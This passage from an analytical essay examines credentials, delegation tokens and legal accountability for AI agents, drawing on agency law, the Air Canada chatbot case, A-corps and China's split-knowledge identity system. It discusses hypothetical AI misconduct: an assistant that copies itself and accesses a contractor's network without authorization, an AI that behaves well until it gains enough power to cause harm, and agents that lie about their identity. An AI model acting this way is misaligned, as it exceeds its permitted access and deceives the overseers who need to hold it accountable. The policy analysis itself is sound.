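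Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, propose an authorization graph. This is a continuously updated record of users, agents, resources and the relationships between them. Suppose a user who can view an engineering folder delegates to an agent for one hour. The system records the delegation and starts a session for the agent in the engineering department's scope. When the agent tries to open the folder, the system checks that:

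- a person with permission to view the folder is at the start of the chain;
- every delegation from that person to the agent is still valid;
- the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the folder.

If the hour ends or an administrator removes the session, the next check fails. A service that relied on a signed token would have to look up such a change separately.

Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules grant an agent access only if all three conditions hold. The proof relies on certain assumptions about the existing permission system and does not protect against false entries in the graph. The agent must also have no way to reach the folder without a check.

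They tested how much adding agents to the graph slowed permission checks, using synthetic versions of Google Drive and Slack permissions in 13 scenarios of up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median time for a check increased by at most 32% and stayed below 7 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled in the largest scenarios, which indicates that some checks were much slower. The version with agents also recorded new delegations during the test, while the baseline only performed checks, so the added relationships may not explain the whole difference.

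These results make the graph look practical for a large company, but they cover speed and memory use, not whether real agents stay within their limits. The design also requires a central system that all the agents can reach and trust, which may be difficult to arrange when Alice and Bob belong to different companies.

### Comparing scopes between services

To enforce attenuation, a service has to check whether one scope is narrower than another. This is easy when both use the same terms, as in Prakash's example, where "search" is narrower than "search and email". It is harder to tell whether one company's "files.read" is narrower than another's "documents.view". The second might exclude confidential files, or it might include comments and earlier versions that the first leaves out.

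*AI Identity*, published in April 2026, finds that services lack a shared vocabulary for making these comparisons. As a result, they cannot automatically reject a delegation that widens the scope under a different name. RFC 8693 leaves the meaning of scopes to each service, and Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to whoever designs each field's policy. Companies that work together regularly could agree on a list of equivalent permissions, but an agent approaching an unfamiliar service would have no such list. If a language model guessed the equivalent scope, the translation problem from the projectAlpha example would return.

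## Does tracing an AI agent to a person make anyone accountable?

Limits on an AI agent will not prevent every mistake, so someone may have to cover the loss from a wrong ticket or a leaked file. A credential that names the person the agent acts for should make that person easier to find, but it does not show that they were at fault or can pay.

### The argument from agency law

The law of agency deals with cases where a principal authorises another party to act for it, and with when the principal is liable for the result. It developed for human agents. South and colleagues apply it to AI agents in roughly these steps:

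1. When an AI agent causes harm or makes a disputed deal, the other side needs someone who can answer for it.
2. Agency law often makes the principal answerable for what a human agent does.
3. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, this can be true even if the principal never gave permission, as long as a reasonable third party would have thought the agent had it.
4. Appearances are a poor guide with AI agents, because traditional ideas of intent, consent and observable authority are hard to apply to them.
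5. A credential lets the third party check the AI agent's authority directly. Courts then have less need for apparent authority, and actions are less likely to end up attributed to the wrong party.

South and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how courts will adapt these doctrines to AI agents. The first four steps are still plausible. The fifth is more doubtful, because apparent authority exists partly to save third parties from investigating. But if checking credentials became normal, a merchant that skipped the check might find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

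### How a visible limit changes apparent authority

South and colleagues' summary of apparent authority leaves out the important condition that the third party's belief must come from something the principal said or did. An agent therefore cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. A delegation token signed by the user is about as clear a statement from the principal as a merchant could get, so it seems more accurate to call the token evidence of authority than to say it makes the doctrine unnecessary.

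If the booking site sells the AI agent a $640 ticket despite the token's $600 limit, the site can hardly claim it reasonably believed the user had authorised the purchase. The user has a much better case than they would if the agent had simply logged in as them.

By contrast, the token did cover the $590 ticket to the wrong city. If the user had named the right city only in the AI agent's private instructions, the site could not have known which city was right, so the user would probably have to pay unless some other consumer protection applied.

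A credential therefore exposes the user to liability for what the agent does within the stated limits, and protects the user only when the agent exceeds them. Someone who approves a very broad token without reading it could be in a worse legal position than someone who never issued one. South and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

### The Air Canada chatbot

South and colleagues' main legal example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A customer had relied on incorrect advice about bereavement fares from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice, but the tribunal disagreed, treating the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure. The preprint's bibliography lists the case's citation, 2024 BCCRT 149, under the name "Patel v. wong" instead.

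The Air Canada decision supports South and colleagues' conclusion that companies may be liable for their AI agents, but not their claim that it highlights a growing need for mechanisms like authenticated delegation. The chatbot was on Air Canada's website, and nobody doubted whose it was. The dispute was about responsibility, so a credential would have given the customer no useful information.

The hospital and insurer example supports credentials better, because there it is unclear whom the AI agent acts for. The Air Canada case may even point to the risk that a company could give its chatbot a credential stating that the chatbot has no authority to describe refund rules, and then use that limit to avoid responsibility for bad advice. A tribunal might not accept this, especially if customers never saw the credential.

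### A credential as a security procedure

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 US states have adopted, recognises that automated systems can take part in making contracts. It also encourages the parties to agree on security procedures for detecting errors. If one party doesn't follow an agreed procedure and so misses an error, the other party may be able to avoid the error's consequences.

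South and colleagues describe authenticated delegation as the digital equivalent of such a procedure. This argument is more practical than the one from Air Canada. Suppose the booking site has agreed with the user to check delegation tokens. If the site skips the check and sells the $640 ticket, the user could argue that the check would have caught the error and that the sale should not stand.

However, this argument applies only if the site has agreed to check tokens. A site does not take on this duty just because an AI agent presents one. The procedure must also be able to catch the error. Checking a price limit, for example, would not catch a ticket to the wrong city.

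UETA also offers relief to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system, if the system provides no reasonable way to correct the mistake. This fits a person who mistypes an order on a website, but whether it helps a person whose own AI agent made the mistake is less clear.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, agree that the law needs to connect AI agents to people, but argue that this solves only part of the problem. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action by an AI system to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. They say Chan and colleagues' IDs for AI systems could provide thin identity but not thick identity. They do not single out South and colleagues' proposal for authenticated delegation, but the same would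 apply to it.

In their opening example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The trail leads to an AI agent that nobody claims, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

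Without thin identity, an inquiry into whether anyone was negligent cannot begin. Arbel and colleagues add that even people who mean no harm have a reason to hide their connection to an AI agent, because using one exposes them to liability. Copying a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

Tracing every agent to its principal might still not settle who was to blame. In the home network example, each principal might have given sensible instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. They list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that controls depend on.

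Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why thin identity is not enough. The practical reason is that the principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. The deeper reason is that even a careful principal cannot predict or supervise everything an AI agent does. They compare this to a murder committed by a Walmart employee. Holding Walmart liable may sometimes make sense, but a legal system that could punish only Walmart could not punish the employee, who is best placed to prevent the crime.

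South and colleagues are more optimistic about supervision. They say authenticated delegation makes the human role explicit and lets people step in to verify decisions and correct errors. But a delegation token records permission that someone gave in advance, and does not ensure that anyone looks at a particular decision. Constant supervision would remove much of the reason for using an AI agent.

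If the law penalises AI agents themselves, it has to penalise the right ones. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. Punishing only one twin also achieves little if each is equally happy when either succeeds. Copies of an AI model could be like the twins in either case, and it is hard to tell from outside which goals they share.

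### Algorithmic corporations

As a remedy, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are.

The A-corp's technical design closely resembles authenticated delegation. The AI system running the A-corp would hold a private key and could issue other AI agents tokens with narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public registry would list the A-corp's keys and could also list each agent's limits, so that a bank could check whether a proposed transaction was within them. The law would treat anything done with a valid A-corp credential as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue sub-agent.

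An A-corp would provide thin identity because a victim could sue it and trace it to its owners. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would normally lose only what they had invested. Courts could make them pay more in some cases, such as fraud or inadequate funding.

Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. An AI agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. The AI system in charge of an A-corp would therefore have reason to give broad powers only to AI agents that share its goals, and to avoid harm that could cost the A-corp its assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources. Those that survived would tend to act like single agents, without anyone deciding how many AIs they contained.

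Arbel and colleagues answer three objections:

- **The proposal treats AI systems as if they were human.** They reply that it requires only goal-directed behaviour, not fear or desire.
- **An AI system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm, and an A-corp would give it resources.** They reply that the law could monitor and seize these resources, that a legal route to acquiring assets makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping it.
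- **A-corps could come to control much of the economy.** They reply that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could tax and regulate A-corps.

The first reply is right that nobody needs to settle whether AI systems have feelings. But the proposal works only if AI systems can reliably protect a company's assets over long periods. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but it falls short of testing an A-corp.

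The human owners could also weaken an AI system's incentive to look after the A-corp's assets. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI system's could take all the assets out and close the A-corp. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might let its AI systems use some of the assets for their own goals, but it is hard to say how many owners would do this.

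The case for thin identity is much stronger and does not depend on A-corps. Arbel and colleagues also make a good argument that voluntary credentials will leave gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car had no chance to ask for its credentials. An AI agent may lie about its identity, and some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to carry credentials for significant public actions and require businesses to check them. A lighter version would start with high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare. South and colleagues' proposal has no comparable legal requirement.

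### What identity providers and services could learn

Authenticated delegation can make harmless actions traceable as well as harmful ones. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID Provider could follow a user's AI agents across services and build a detailed profile. A provider could also require services to share their logs. Large providers might also become more entrenched, since services would have a reason to accept the few that most people already use.

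South and colleagues suggest two main protections within OpenID Connect: giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user or agent, and limiting the sharing of logs. The pseudonyms make it harder for an airline and a hotel to discover that they have the same customer. They do much less to stop the provider from making that connection, because it creates the pseudonyms and knows whom they belong to. Verifiable credentials would address this problem more directly.

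Services could also learn a lot from an agent's credentials. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify an AI agent. Reasons include assigning liability, providing a better service and blocking malicious requests, and each requires different information. In some cases, a service may not need to identify the agent at all.

She is especially concerned about what an agent's instructions reveal. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone wants to travel, but an instruction to an agent could also show that the person has a medical condition, has a limited budget and wants to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The optional goal summary in a delegation token could pass this information to a booking site, which usually needs only the route, the dates and the spending limit.

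### Splitting the record between two agencies

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that a service can hold someone accountable without knowing who they are. What matters for legal claims, in their view, is a reliable path from an action to a definite person or organisation, which the authorities can follow through due process. They describe a national identity system for AI agents in China that keeps this path closed to businesses. It works as follows for an individual:

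1. The user proves their identity, including through a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number and confirmation that the user is real. It does not pass on the user's name.
3. The center links the reference number to the agent's public key and issues a credential to the agent.
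4. The agent uses the credential to prove to a service that a verified principal stands behind it. The service keeps a record of the proof but does not learn who the principal is.

The ministry knows whose name goes with the reference number and the center knows which agents go with it, but neither knows both. This is the arrangement that He and colleagues call "split-knowledge binding". To trace an agent, a legal authority must first compel the center to hand over the reference number and then compel the ministry to identify the person.

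He and colleagues contrast this with South and colleagues' proposal, which they classify as basing accountability on revealing identity. This slightly overstates the difference, since South and colleagues also suggest credentials that reveal only what a service needs. But their main design lets a service ask the provider for more information about the user, while the Chinese system withholds the user's identity from every business.

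The split protects against businesses and against a data breach at one agency, but it offers little protection against the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that both agencies belong to the same state and that no technical control would stop an improper request backed by enough authority. The system does not notify the person, and no single body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to audit a complete trace. The center can also link all of a person's agents to one another.

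A victim has to start a legal process to find out who is responsible, which may be too much trouble for a dispute over one plane ticket. Even a successful trace may lead to the wrong person, because someone could pay or coerce another person to pass the identity check once and then link any number of agents to that person. Authenticated delegation has a similar weakness, since a login shows only who controls an account.

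Sub-agents that share a parent agent's connection to the system also share its key, so a trace can identify the person behind the group but not which sub-agent acted. This small version of the thick identity problem could make it harder to work out what went wrong.

He and colleagues are not independent of the project. The first author founded a company that helped develop the system and holds shares in the joint venture that runs it, and the others work for institutions involved in the project. Their paper is unusually open about the system's weaknesses, but it reports no results from real use because they wrote it before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026. They intend to report how often misuse occurs and how often authorities trace an agent, but they note that zero traces could mean either that the system deters misuse or that few people use it.

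The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well technical AI safeguards work in practice. It is too early to tell whether agent credentials would help more victims get compensation, or how much privacy users would give up in return.
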